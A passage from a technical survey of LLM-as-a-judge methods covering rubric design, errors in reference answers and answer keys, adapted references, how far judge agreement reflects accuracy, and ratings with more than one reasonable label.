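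Each biology question instead had its own rubric, a list of between 1 and 22 items written by biologists. The "single rubric" for these questions was therefore already much like a marking scheme, and the judge applied all of it in one call, as ProofBench's judges did. So RAND's result is evidence against judging the items separately, not against having a detailed list.

Even that evidence is mixed. On the biology questions, judging item by item increased the error of the two larger GPT models but reduced it for the three smaller judges, most clearly for Claude 3.5 Haiku. There were only 48 questions, so most of these differences could be due to chance. On the other biology task, which tested whether AI agents could order DNA through a supplier's software, judging item by item was worse for all five judges, none of which was a reasoning model.

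Other researchers have had more success with separate judgments. *Ask, Don't Judge* splits each criterion into yes-or-no questions and has a model answer them independently. Its scores matched or beat G-Eval's on summaries and dialogues. This shows that splitting can work well, but G-Eval is a weak baseline, since it also did worse than simpler strategies on competition mathematics.

Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Autorubric*, present an open-source grading tool that by default judges each criterion in a separate call, so that a good impression on one criterion cannot influence the next. Criteria can have negative weights to deduct points, and the judge may answer that it cannot assess a criterion. On 27 yes-or-no criteria for college chemistry answers, Gemini 3 Flash agreed with human graders on 78.0% of decisions, and on 80.7% when the prompt included five graded examples. A small model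 that earlier researchers had trained for the task reached 86.8%. These figures do not test RAND's claim, because they include no comparison with a judge that applies all the criteria in one call.

Precise criteria still leave room for interpretation. Rao and Callison-Burch had Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash apply 931 yes-or-no criteria to reports from three AI research tools. The two models agreed on 78.5% of decisions, a kappa of 0.53. They disagreed on 14% to 15% of the criteria about depth or listing particular items, but on 27.9% of those about critical analysis. A judge has less to interpret when a criterion names a fact or result than when it requires insight.

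In another test, the choice of judge mattered more than the tool's settings. With the same default settings, exact agreement with the reference labels was 60.4% for Gemini 3 Flash, 51.0% for GPT-5.4-nano and 19.4% for Llama 3.1 8B. Adding graded examples or shuffling the answer options helped some judges and hurt others.

### Where the criteria come from

A rubric can also make a judge less accurate than having none. In the Meta study *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) had models write criteria for each question and apply them one at a time. The answer with the higher total weight of satisfied criteria won. The table shows accuracy on JudgeBench and on PPE, a large set of human preferences between chatbot answers.

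| Criteria | GPT-4o, JudgeBench | GPT-4o, PPE | Llama 3.1 405B, JudgeBench | Llama 3.1 405B, PPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6 | 67.1 | 57.4 | 66.9 |
| Written from the question alone | 42.9 | 55.2 | 41.5 | 56.7 |
| Written with sample answers | 66.8 | 64.7 | 56.0 | 65.9 |
| Refined, equal weights | 70.0 | 71.2 | 61.1 | 68.2 |
| Refined, adjusted weights | 73.3 | 73.7 | 64.8 | 70.9 |

Criteria that a model wrote from the question alone lowered accuracy by 10 to 16 points. A model that cannot solve a question can still write sensible-sounding criteria, such as clear reasoning or a complete explanation, and a wrong answer may satisfy them all. Two answers that satisfy the same criteria also get the same score, so the judge has no winner to pick. These ties may be why accuracy on JudgeBench fell below 50%.

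The refined version, Recursive Rubric Decomposition, starts with criteria that a model writes after seeing eight sample answers. If more than two of the samples satisfy a criterion, the model splits it into narrower ones. The system discards criteria that favor a weak model's answers over a stronger model's, and criteria that overlap with others. It stops after 15 rejected proposals. On JudgeBench, the average list grew from 7.4 criteria to about 20.

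The weights matter because similar criteria can count the same quality several times. Shen and colleagues derive an upper limit on the probability of a wrong verdict. In the simplest case, there are *m* criteria with equal weight. Each has the same tendency *μ* to favor the better answer and the same random variation *σ*², and the errors of any two have a correlation of *ρ*:

P(wrong verdict) ≤ exp(−*mμ*² / (2*σ*²[1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*]))

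The *m* criteria are thus equivalent to *m* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*) independent ones. If *ρ* is 0.1, going from 7 criteria to 20 raises this number from 4.4 to 6.9. If *ρ* is 0.5, it rises only from 1.75 to 1.9. The adjusted weights reduce the influence of criteria that tend to agree with each other.

The sample answers probably explain much of the gain on JudgeBench. GPT-4o wrote half of them and Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger reasoning model, wrote the rest. When all the samples came from GPT-4o, the refined criteria with adjusted weights reached 62.3% accuracy, compared with 72.4% when all came from Gemini. With equal weights and only GPT-4o's samples, accuracy was 57.4%, barely above the 55.6% without criteria. Gemini's samples probably often contained the correct solution, so criteria based on them could include some of the information that a reference answer supplies.

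This largely reconciles the Meta results with ProofBench. A model wrote the criteria in both studies, but ProofBench's model used an official solution, while the criteria that did badly on JudgeBench were based on the question alone. DeCE's criteria came from lawyers' answers, and RAND's lists for the biology questions came from biologists. Detailed criteria seem to help when they are based on knowledge of what a correct answer contains.

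How the judge applies the criteria seems to matter less, at least for these tasks. The Meta judges still improved when they assessed each criterion separately, as did RAND's smaller judges on the biology questions. Separate judgments are riskier for proofs, where the value of one step depends on another.

Many PPE questions have no single correct answer, so knowledge of the right answer cannot explain the results there. Both judges did slightly worse with criteria based on sample answers than with no criteria, and only the refined lists helped. For open-ended requests, a few good answers are therefore not enough to produce a useful checklist. A person or procedure also has to remove criteria that overlap or reward the wrong things. The Meta procedure does this by assuming that the stronger model's answer is better, an assumption that Shen and colleagues advise against where people may prefer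 caution, brevity or a refusal.

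## Wrong references and correct answers that differ from the reference

A marking scheme or checklist inherits any mistake in the reference behind it. Even with a clear prompt, a reference can lead to wrong verdicts in three ways:

| Failure | Example | Typical result |
|---|---|---|
| The reference is wrong | It puts the area of a triangle at 0 when the area is 3 | A judge that follows it rejects the correct answer |
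| The reference is right but narrow | It is one of many good endings to a story | The judge marks down a good ending that differs from it |
| The judge does not follow the reference | The judge believes that another answer is correct | It rejects an answer that matches the reference |

All three problems can lead a judge to mark a good answer incorrect, but their remedies differ and can conflict. Stricter instructions to follow the reference help when a judge ignores correct references, but they do more damage when the reference is wrong.

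### A triangle with no area

One MT-Bench question asks for the area of a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (−1, 1) and (3, 3). The standard formula is

area = ½ |*x*₁(*y*₂ − *y*₃) + *x*₂(*y*₃ − *y*₁) + *x*₃(*y*₁ − *y*₂)|

For these corners, the three terms are 0, −3 and −3, so the area is 3. The MT-Bench reference, which GPT-4 wrote, uses the same formula but drops a minus sign. Its terms are 0, 3 and −3, which add up to 0, so it wrongly states that the three points lie on one line. The points form a triangle because the two sides that meet at (0, 0) have different slopes, −1 and 1.

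A judge that follows this reference rejects the correct answer, 3, and accepts the wrong answer, 0. Step-by-step comparison does not help, because the judge would mark the candidate's correct second term as contradicting the reference and write a precise explanation for the wrong verdict.

Krumdick and colleagues checked all 40 references for MT-Bench's math and reasoning questions and found that 15 were wrong or inconsistent, which left 62.5% sound. Each of the five models they used as judges answered a larger share of the same questions correctly, from 65% to 85%.

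### Judges with deliberately wrong references

Krumdick and colleagues tested the effect of wrong references by editing human-written ones to give a wrong answer in the same style. The prompt told the judges that the reference "is always correct". On questions that GPT-4o could answer, agreement with the human labels fell to a kappa of 0.21, less than half its level with no reference or an unrelated one. The judges rarely accepted wrong answers, but they rejected many correct ones.

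But the judges did not follow the wrong references completely. A judge that did would have rejected almost every answer and had a kappa near 0. Most of the remaining acceptances were errors, but GPT-4o, unlike the other judges, sometimes explicitly overruled the reference. In one case, the altered reference had swapped the definitions of annuities and individual retirement accounts. GPT-4o wrote that the reference contained "significant inaccuracies" and marked the answer correct.

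A judge that writes its own reference can cause the same damage by accident. In *Do Before You Judge* (2025), judges that used their own answers as references did better where those answers were right and worse where the answers were wrong.

### Recent audits of answer keys

Researchers have found errors in many answer keys, including some that experts wrote. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed all 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam. They confirmed 668 without changes, revised 1,143 and marked the other 689 as uncertain. A revision could change the question, the answer or the worked solution, so these figures are not a count of wrong answers. Eight models scored on average 7 to 10 percentage points higher on the revised benchmark, and 30 to 40 points higher on the items where the original question or answer was wrong.

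In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists examine apparent model errors on six physics benchmarks. Of 308 cases, the physicists blamed 194 on the question or reference, 95 on the grader and 19 on the model. After corrections, GPT-5.6-Sol's score rose from 47.3% to 78.7% on the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam and from 61.0% to 87.2% on CMT-Benchmark, which covers condensed matter theory.

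The increase on CMT-Benchmark is more trustworthy. There, the experts audited all 50 questions, repaired 29 and dropped one, and the grading method stayed the same. On the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, they audited only the 98 questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had failed in every attempt of a separate run, then removed the 86 they found flawed. The model's score rose because fewer questions remained, as its average number of correct answers went from about 96 of 202 to 91 of 116. Removing flawed questions is reasonable, but any flawed questions that the model had passed at least once in the separate run stayed in, so the corrected score may be too high.

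Models can do some of this auditing. In *From Small to Large* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 checked the answer keys of 612 medical questions, most of them questions on which the leading models disagreed. It chose its own answer before rating the key, without seeing any model's answer. A second reviewer, told to defend the published key, examined the 136 objections and upheld 125. Removing those 125 questions raised the accuracy of all twelve models by two to three points but barely changed their ranking. No people checked the flagged keys, so some of those 125 keys may be correct.

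Errors also spread because new benchmarks often reuse old questions. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land (2026) traced some wrong labels back to the source datasets. Item response theory estimates the ability of test takers and the properties of questions from the same set of results, which can reveal questions with suspicious answer patterns. Of the questions that Land's method flagged, 81% had wrong or subjective labels, compared with 3% of the others.

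### The cost of errors as models improve

A wrong reference does the most harm to the models that know the most. Suppose 10% of the references are wrong, the judge follows them all, and no candidate answer happens to match a wrong reference. If the errors are unrelated to what the models know, the results are as follows:

| Model's true accuracy | Measured accuracy | Share of its "errors" that are really correct answers |
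|---|---|---|
| 40% | 36% | 6% |
| 80% | 72% | 29% |
| 95% | 85.5% | 66% |

Wrong references matter little for the weakest model, but about two thirds of the strongest model's apparent errors are correct answers. Anyone who studies those errors to find the model's weaknesses will mostly find mistakes in the references.

The models keep their order in this example because the errors affect them all in proportion. Real errors affect models less evenly. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) warns that, when systems are tested on identifying which meaning of a word a sentence uses, a few percent of wrong labels can determine the ranking if the leading systems are within a point of each other.

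Wrong reference answers can also raise the scores of models that reproduce their errors. Land found that one leading reward model agreed with 78% of the detected wrong labels, compared with 38% for its peers. Its training data may have included the benchmark, or its developers may have optimized the model too closely for it.

Once a judge, too, is right more often than the references, following them strictly lowers its accuracy, as it would have on the uncorrected MT-Bench questions.

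### One good answer among many

Many requests have a wide range of good answers, which researchers call the one-to-many problem. In the simplest case, the answers differ only in notation. In one physics problem in the audit by Ansari and colleagues, GPT-5.6-Sol gave a rope's tension as *P*/(3√6), and the reference gave it as √6*P*/18. These are equal, but the benchmark's rule-based grader gave no credit. Such errors made up 88 of the 130 audited cases on the two benchmarks with rule-based graders, and 3 of 22 on a benchmark that also used an LLM judge.

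Differences in content are harder to judge. One test asked for an ending to a story that begins with a two-year-old eating an apple. In the human reference, the child chokes on the apple and recovers. In the candidate ending, someone brings apples from class and drops them. Human raters gave the candidate 3.8 out of 5. GPT-4 gave it 1 when comparing it with the reference, although the comparison could show little except that the stories differed.

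### Adapting the reference to the answer

This example comes from Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *REVISEVAL*, who propose writing a new reference for each candidate answer. For pointwise judging, their method has two steps:

1. A model revises the candidate answer to meet the instruction and the judging criteria better. If the answer is already good enough, the model returns it unchanged.
2. The judge compares the original answer with the revised one and gives a score.

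For pairwise judging, the system randomly picks one of the two answers to revise. The reviser also sees the other answer, with a warning that it is not necessarily better. The judge then compares both answers with the revised text. Revising each answer separately worked less well. Merging the two answers also worked less well and tended to produce illogical text.

For the apple story, the revised ending kept the plot but explained that the child had dropped the apples by accident and struggled to pick them up. With this reference, GPT-4 criticized the original's coherence and gave it 3 out of 5, much closer to the human score.

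The table shows results with GPT-4 as both judge and reviser. The first four rows give the rank correlation with human scores, multiplied by 100. Their ordinary references were written by people. The last three rows give the percentage of pairs judged correctly, and their ordinary references were GPT-4's own answers.

| Task | No reference | Ordinary reference | Adapted reference |
|---|---|---|---|
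| Translation | 34.6 | 41.5 | 40.7 |
| Summaries | 31.8 | 32.6 | 33.6 |
| Text from data | 38.0 | 37.4 | 37.9 |
| Story endings | 23.8 | 17.6 | 25.1 |
| MT-Bench | 81.2 | 81.5 | 83.0 |
| AlpacaFarm (chat requests) | 70.9 | 67.7 | 72.9 |
| LLMBar | 72.6 | 79.9 | 79.0 |

Story judging was worse with the human reference than with no reference, and the adapted reference undid that drop. In translation, where a good answer usually resembles the reference, the ordinary reference did slightly better than the adapted one. It also did better on LLMBar, but only by about four pairs. The extra computation does not explain the gains, since a majority vote over three judgments without a reference still did worse on all three pairwise sets.

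### Faults that survive the revision

An adapted reference may keep the faults of the answer it came from. If a candidate puts the area of the triangle at 0 and the reviser misses the lost minus sign, the reference will also be 0, and the two will match perfectly when the judge compares them.

Zhang and colleagues reply that models are much more likely to keep correct passages than wrong ones, and that an error left in the reference should do little harm in pairwise judging. Suppose answer 1 contains an error and two good points, and answer 2 contains the same two good points and a third. If the reviser keeps the error but adds the third point, the reference is equally close to both answers, and the judge does no worse than it would without a reference.

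That reply holds only if the reviser adds the third point. If the reviser returns answer 1 unchanged, which the prompt allows, the reference is the same as the worse answer. In pointwise judging, the reviser has no second answer to draw on.

The results on factual questions are better than the objection suggests. On JudgeBench, adapted references raised GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy from 52.6% to 63.7% and GPT-4o's from 50.3% to 64.0%. On GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, adapted references made little difference. GPT-4 Turbo picked the correct answer in 68.6% of pairs without a reference, 69.2% with an adapted one and 55.8% with an answer it had written separately. So revision seems to avoid the harm done by a wrong self-written reference, but it cannot supply knowledge that the reviser lacks.

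One improvement would be to show the reviser a verified solution, so that the adapted reference follows the candidate's route but reaches the right result. Zhang and colleagues created the correct answers for their GPQA pairs this way. The method would be worth testing for judging.

### Several references and equivalent routes

Several references can cover more good answers than one, but the benefit depends on how they differ. Div-Ref, an older method, has a model paraphrase a human reference and averages the scores. In a test by Zhang and colleagues with ten paraphrases and GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, this raised the rank correlation with human scores on summaries from 0.40 to 0.44, slightly above the 0.41 for an adapted reference. On story endings, the paraphrases reached only 0.27, against 0.35 for an adapted reference. Ten paraphrases of the choking story all describe the same event, so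 they don't cover good endings in which something else happens.

References with different content should help more, though voting over references from several models added little in the RefEval experiments. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo revise each MT-Bench answer five times, each time to improve a different quality, such as accuracy or depth. A majority vote over the resulting verdicts raised accuracy from 83.0% to 84.1%. For proofs, RefGrader instead picks the reference whose approach is closest to that of the candidate proof.

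The easiest option is to tell the judge to accept any equivalent answer or valid approach. This covers answers that nobody anticipated, but the judge must recognize them without help from the reference. In the ProofBench tests, this flexible wording worked well for the strongest judge but made two weaker ones too generous.

*When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* reports that judges given only a reference wrongly accepted 5 of 624 answers and wrongly rejected 66, mostly because the references were incomplete. For short factual answers, a judge can therefore usually trust a match with the reference, but it should check a mismatch against independent facts before rejecting the answer.

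### Judges that do not follow the reference

Judges can also reject answers that plainly match the reference. *Judging Against the Reference* tested this with 13 judges and questions from four datasets. The researchers replaced each correct reference with a false one, then wrote two candidate answers, one matching the correct reference and one matching the false one. A judge that follows the false reference should accept only the second answer.

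Some replacements were random answers of the same general type, such as the actor Bing Russell as Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*. Others were plausible mistakes, such as the claim that Iceland consists of a series of glaciers instead of volcanoes. The table shows how often, in percent, six of the judges accepted an answer that matched the false reference. NQ-Open contains general knowledge questions, and SciQ contains science questions.

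| Judge | NQ-Open, random | NQ-Open, plausible | SciQ, random | SciQ, plausible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.8 | 71.2 | 14.0 | 60.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 50.3 | 80.7 | 32.1 | 76.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 54.3 | 98.4 | 30.3 | 94.1 |
| Qwen 3 30B | 50.6 | 96.0 | 14.7 | 81.8 |
| Qwen 3 30B, thinking | 98.2 | 99.3 | 94.4 | 97.2 |
| GPT-5 | 98.7 | 99.6 | 98.8 | 99.8 |

GPT-4o followed the false references least, which fits the experiment by Krumdick and colleagues, where it was the only judge to overrule references. The two reasoning models in the table nearly always accepted the matching answer. Newer judges may therefore have less of this problem, although a smaller thinking model, Qwen 3 4B, did worse. With random replacements on SciQ, it rejected the true answer, which contradicted the reference, only 24% of the time.

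Judges seem to grade less accurately with a false reference because it conflicts with their own answers. When the false reference was the judge's own mistaken answer, the judges graded about as accurately as with the original references. They followed the false reference least on well-known, unchanging facts and most on facts that change quickly. Following the reference on fast-changing facts is useful because a judge's information about recent events is often out of date.

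Instructions helped GPT-4o only partly. On SciQ, its accuracy was 48.7 points lower with random replacements than with the original references. Telling it to rely solely on the reference reduced the gap to 34.1 points, while asking for step-by-step reasoning increased it to 66.2 points. In the Mowgli example, GPT-4o reasoned that the reference was wrong and that the answer should be Shere Khan, then rejected the matching answer. With plausible replacements, asking for step-by-step reasoning reduced the gap on all four datasets.

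A random replacement is an extreme test, and a sensible human grader would also suspect a mistake if the key named Bing Russell. Real errors in answer keys are usually more plausible, and judges mostly follow them. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues, 2026), five recent models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, marked school and university physics answers. When given false solutions, the models marked less accurately but still ranked the answers in much the same order as human markers did. They apparently deferred to the false solutions when setting marks but could still, to some extent, tell better answers from worse ones.

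Ignoring a reference is not always clearly a mistake. In a check of 30 verdicts in *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (2026), the judge's only error concerned the question "The cat in the hat boy and girl?". The reference was based on the assumption that the user wanted to know who played the girl in the 2003 film. The judge accepted a candidate answer explaining that the boy and girl have no names, which broke the rule of grading against the reference but was arguably fair to the answer.

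### Obeying, overruling or flagging

Strictly following the reference makes sense when it defines what counts as correct, as a company's refund policy or a course's marking convention does. The judge's outside knowledge can then only introduce errors. Strictness also keeps scores comparable, because the judge holds every answer to the same standard. When the reference is someone's attempt to state a fact, the reference may be wrong and the judge right, so there is a stronger case for letting the judge overrule it.

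The value of letting a judge overrule the reference depends on how many references are wrong. Suppose 5 references in 100 are wrong, and a judge corrects 4 of them but also wrongly overrules 5 of the 95 good ones. The judge then applies a wrong standard to 6 questions instead of 5. Overruling reduces the number of wrong standards only if the judge is right more than half the time it overrules a reference.

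Audits suggest that when models agree on an answer that differs from the key, how often the key is wrong varies widely. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) flagged cybersecurity questions on which at least half of the models agreed on an answer that differed from the key. A GPT-5.4 system that searched authoritative sources found the key wrong in 23.8% of the cases it checked and correct in 65.4%, so letting the majority overrule the key would have replaced more correct keys than wrong ones. On 94 of the medical questions, all twelve models failed and at least eight agreed on another answer. The reviewer upheld an objection to the key in 59 of these.

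Flagging avoids having to choose. The judge grades by the reference and records any objection separately, and a person decides whether to change the reference. In the example above, a person would review 9 questions and, if every decision was right, leave only one wrong reference in use. The prompt could read:

> Grade the answer by the reference, even if you think the reference is wrong. Then state separately whether the reference seems wrong, incomplete or based on only one reading of the question. If so, give the shortest check that shows the problem.

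The shortest check for the triangle is that two sides have different slopes, which takes a reviewer seconds. After correcting the reference, the project can regrade every answer to that question. If the verdicts serve as training rewards, the project can leave out disputed questions until someone settles them.

Some human graders already work this way. Krumdick and colleagues told their annotators to note any error in a reference but to grade as if the reference were correct. *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025), a large collection of graded proofs, let its human judges mark a problem or reference solution as malformed, abstain, or label a grade as uncertain. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* describes a similar process for correcting labels, in which models propose changes and independent experts decide on them under a fixed rule.

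A judge that has just read a persuasive wrong answer may object to a good reference, so it is safer to check references in a separate run without the candidate answers, as the medical audit did. Flagging will also miss errors that the judge shares with the reference's author, especially when the same model writes the reference and checks it. Reviewing a random sample of unflagged references gives an estimate of how many such errors remain.

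## Agreement between judges and the accuracy of their verdicts

A common argument for narrower judging prompts is that judges agree more when they use them. The argument has three steps:

1. A narrower prompt makes judges agree more often.
2. They agree more because the prompt leaves less to interpret.
3. With less to interpret, they give more accurate verdicts.

Reference-guided prompts usually raise agreement between judges. RefEval raised it on all five datasets, but the definition of truth that Badshah and Sajjad added to their prompt lowered agreement.

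Judges can agree without being accurate when they fill the same gap in their instructions in the same way. The Thai bar regulation did not specify how to grade an answer that omits the deciding section of the code, yet most of the 26 models gave such answers similar scores. A prompt can also raise agreement by pushing judges towards one label, because judges that accept nearly every answer will mostly agree.

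The third step fails when a rule is clear but wrong. The exact-match program that graded trivia answers used a rule that needed no interpretation, so two copies of it would always agree. But it rejected nearly every correct answer from one Llama 2 model, so only 44% of its verdicts on that model's answers were correct.

### What agreement reveals about accuracy

If two judges mark answers correct or incorrect and disagree about one, exactly one of them is right. If they agree, they are both right or both wrong. Let *A* be the share of answers on which they agree and *W* the share on which both are wrong. Then

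average accuracy = (1 + *A*) / 2 − *W*

If judges agree on 70% of verdicts, their average accuracy is at most 85%, so low agreement is a reliable sign of errors. High agreement is much less informative, because judges that always agree can have any accuracy from 0% to 100%.

The formula also explains how RefEval could raise accuracy on LLMBar-Adversarial by 7 points when agreement rose by only 2. If both figures cover the same verdicts, the extra agreement accounts for only 1 of those 7 points, and the other 6 came from a fall in shared errors, from 20% of verdicts to 14%.

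### When every judge follows the same wrong reference

In the triangle question from MT-Bench, the correct area is 3, but the reference gives 0. Suppose six candidate answers give 3, two give 0 and two give 6. Suppose also that without a reference, each judge is right 80% of the time and the judges' errors are independent. As a limiting case, assume that judges given the reference always follow it.

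| Prompt | Agreement between two judges | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No reference | 68% | 80% |
| Correct reference (3) | 100% | 100% |
| Wrong reference (0) | 100% | 20% |

With the wrong reference, the judges reject the six correct answers and accept the two that repeat the reference's mistake. They correctly reject only the two answers of 6. Agreement is the same in the last two rows, and kappa between the judges is 1 in both, so correcting for chance does not help. Adding more judges or taking a majority vote does not help either.

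Real judges sometimes overrule a wrong reference, as GPT-4o did. If the other judges follow the reference, the judge that is right lowers the agreement. A developer who chooses prompts or judges by agreement alone would then rate that judge lower.

### Two consistent judges and nine human raters

A judge's agreement with itself is no more reliable a sign of accuracy than its agreement with other judges. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had two small models from 2024 score 300 answers on a scale from 0 to 100. GPT-2, a tiny model, had written the answers to 100 questions on facts, mathematics, reasoning, writing and following instructions. The judges received no reference answers, but their rubric named five criteria and described five ranges of scores. Each judge scored every answer three times, and nine people scored the same answers independently.

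| Measure | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers with three identical scores | 97.3% | 92.3% |
| Correlation with the average human score | 0.275 | 0.340 |
| Mean absolute error, in points | 27.7 | 18.6 |
| Average score above (+) the human score | +23.0 | +9.5 |

Llama was the more consistent but less accurate judge. The human raters' scores had an average pairwise correlation of 0.967, so disagreement among them cannot explain the low correlations.

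The two judges' scores had a correlation of 0.531, higher than either judge's correlation with the human scores (0.275 and 0.340). If the judges had nothing in common except what the human scores measure, their correlation would be about 0.275 × 0.340, or 0.09. They apparently shared a standard, or a set of mistakes, that the human raters did not. A shared preference for long answers is an unlikely cause, since Llama's scores rose slightly with length and Qwen's fell slightly.

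Llama's and Qwen's scores also correlated more strongly with the human scores on factual questions (0.59 for Llama and 0.68 for Qwen) than on mathematics (0.03 and 0.51).

The raters agreed unusually closely for scores that cover writing as well as facts. Tiwari does not specify whether they used the judges' rubric, and if they used another standard, some of the gap reflects different instructions rather than poor judgment. The study is a clear example of consistency without accuracy, but Tiwari did not vary the prompt, so it does not show how a narrower prompt would have affected the results.

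### Human graders who saw the same reference

Even a comparison with human labels can mislead if the humans and the judge had the same materials. Krumdick and colleagues told their annotators to grade "only with respect to the reference answer" and gave them these rules:

| Candidate answer | Label |
|---|---|
| Its final answer disagrees with the reference | Incorrect |
| Its final answer agrees, but its intermediate steps disagree | Incorrect |
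| It agrees and adds information that is not obviously wrong based on the reference | Correct |
| It agrees except for rounding or approximation | Correct |
| It agrees but leaves out some information | Depends on how crucial the information is; if unsure, lean towards "correct" or mark it unsure |

The labels therefore measure agreement with the reference. A judge given the same reference has an advantage over one without it, even on borderline answers that the annotators might have labeled differently if they had used another correct reference.

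This probably matters little for most of these questions. The researchers designed the business questions to have unambiguous answers, and people checked each reference at least twice. When a reference is right and the question has one answer, agreeing with the reference and being correct are nearly the same. The judges also received none of the annotators' rules, so shared rules cannot explain the gain.

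The researchers' test with different kinds of reference offers a partial check. On questions GPT-4o had answered correctly, its verified solutions produced about two thirds as much gain as the human references, even though the annotators had not used these solutions as their standard.

However, the annotators had verified GPT-4o's solutions against the human references, and a solution that contradicted its reference would have failed. The check therefore changes the wording of the standard but not its content. It also leaves out the questions GPT-4o got wrong, where the human references helped most.

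The labels are also less certain than a single kappa suggests. All three annotators agreed on 54% of the answers, and two of the three agreed on about another third. The researchers dropped the rest, so their results exclude the answers that people found hardest to judge.

### ProofBench with a different marking scheme

ProofBench has a similar overlap, since the experts and the judges used the same marking schemes. Those schemes influence how many points a grader gives for unfinished work.

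*Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* tests how much this matters. The researchers left the expert scores unchanged but gave o3 new schemes. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote one set with the same prompt as before, and o3 wrote the other. In the table, rank agreement (Kendall's tau, which runs from −1 to 1) measures how similarly o3 and the experts ordered the proofs of each problem.

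| What o3 received | Mean absolute error | Scores within one point | Rank agreement | Average score above or below the experts' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference only | 1.330 | 65.3% | 0.481 | +0.48 |
| Reference and the experts' scheme | 0.964 | 76.5% | 0.502 | −0.01 |
| Reference and Gemini's new scheme | 1.156 | 70.0% | 0.515 | +0.22 |
| Reference and o3's scheme | 1.196 | 70.4% | 0.460 | +0.02 |

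Adding the experts' scheme to the reference lowered the error by 0.37 points. Gemini's new scheme lowered it by 0.17 and o3's by 0.13. So roughly half or more of the measured benefit of the experts' scheme depended on o3 having the same scheme as the experts. This estimate is approximate, partly because the reference-only prompt also had different instructions and a general scoring scale.

The new schemes may have been worse, which is a plausible explanation of the loss for o3's scheme, which came from a different model, but less so for Gemini's, which came from the same model and prompt as the original. With Gemini's new scheme, o3 ordered the proofs about as well as before but gave higher scores. A different convention for awarding points would have this effect. For example, if one scheme gives 2 points for a lemma and another gives 3, two graders using different schemes will differ by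 a point even when both recognize a valid proof of the lemma.

### Separating shared instructions from better judgment

ProofBench varied the judge's scheme but had only one set of expert scores. A fuller test would vary both. Two teams would each write a marking scheme without seeing the other's, and two panels of experts would grade the same proofs, one with each scheme. The judge would then grade every proof with scheme 1, with scheme 2 and with no scheme:

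| Judge's prompt | Compared with panel 1 (scheme 1) | Compared with panel 2 (scheme 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Scheme 1 | Same instructions | Different instructions |
| Scheme 2 | Different instructions | Same instructions |
| No scheme | Baseline | Baseline |

If a scheme brings the judge's scores closer even to those of the panel that used the other scheme, the improvement does not depend on identical instructions and is better evidence of good judgment. Any further gain when the judge and the panel share a scheme comes from the shared instructions. The difference between the two panels' scores shows how much disagreement the schemes create, and if that difference averages 0.6 points, no judge can match both panels exactly.

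Some labels do not depend on a scheme. Researchers can plant an error in a correct proof, as Ospanov and colleagues did, and test whether the judge finds it. For questions with short answers, annotators can work out the answer themselves before seeing any reference.

Giving the judge and the examiners the same instructions is reasonable if the judge's job is to apply those instructions. An exam board that wants its own scheme applied should test the judge against examiners who use that scheme. But the result measures how well the judge follows that scheme, and may not carry over to another board's.

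### Questions with more than one reasonable label

All these comparisons assume that each answer has one correct label. *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* describes two ways this assumption can fail. An instruction may be ambiguous because it lacks the context needed to understand what the speaker meant, or vague because a central concept, such as "stereotype", is poorly defined. In both cases, a careful rater may consider several labels reasonable.

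Most studies still require one label, a method called forced choice. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* compares it with response sets, in which a rater marks every label that could reasonably apply. For a comment that may be toxic, the possible response sets are {toxic}, {not toxic} and {toxic, not toxic}. If *f* is the probability that a rater who accepts both labels picks "toxic" when forced to choose, then

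P(picks "toxic") = P({toxic}) + *f* × P({toxic, not toxic})

Suppose 60% of raters pick "toxic" when forced to choose one label. Perhaps 60% consider only "toxic" reasonable and 40% consider only "not toxic" reasonable, or perhaps 30% accept only "toxic", 10% accept only "not toxic", and 60% accept both and choose at random. The forced labels look the same, but the share of raters who consider "toxic" reasonable is 60% in the first case and 90% in the second. The researchers prove that forced labels determine the response sets only if the task is fully specified, meaning it tells raters what to do when several labels seem reasonable.

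### How forced labels can pick the wrong judge

A judge may understand the borderline cases exactly as people do but resolve them differently when it has to choose. Suppose people and two judges label 100 comments:

| Comments | Labels people find reasonable | People's forced label | Judge A's forced label | Judge B's forced label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | toxic | toxic | toxic | toxic for 15, not toxic for 5 |
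| 50 | not toxic | not toxic | not toxic | not toxic |
| 30 | both | not toxic | toxic | not toxic |

Judge B matches 95 of the forced labels and Judge A only 70, so standard validation selects B. But if the judges may mark every reasonable label, A marks both labels for the 30 borderline comments and matches people on all 100 comments. B marks only one label for each borderline comment and misses five clearly toxic comments, so it matches people on 65. If a website's policy is to remove anything arguably toxic, A makes the right decision every time and B is wrong about 35 comments.

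*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* reports that, across 11 rating tasks and 9 commercial models, judges selected with forced-choice labels performed up to 31% worse than those selected with response sets. In a toxicity task with eight judges, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first and Mistral Small seventh under forced choice, but Mistral Small ranked first with response sets.

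The researchers started from existing forced labels rather than collecting response sets from people, and assumed how often raters who had picked the negative label would also have accepted the positive one. They varied this assumed rate over the range they had estimated for the judges. For the fluency of summaries, the estimates ran from about 0.1 to 0.53, depending on the judge. The experiments therefore show how badly forced labels can mislead, but they don't measure how often this happens with real raters.

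The paper recommends four remedies for different situations:

- **The task can be made clearer.** Tell raters how to resolve borderline cases, for example by adding a "maybe" option and defining when to use it.
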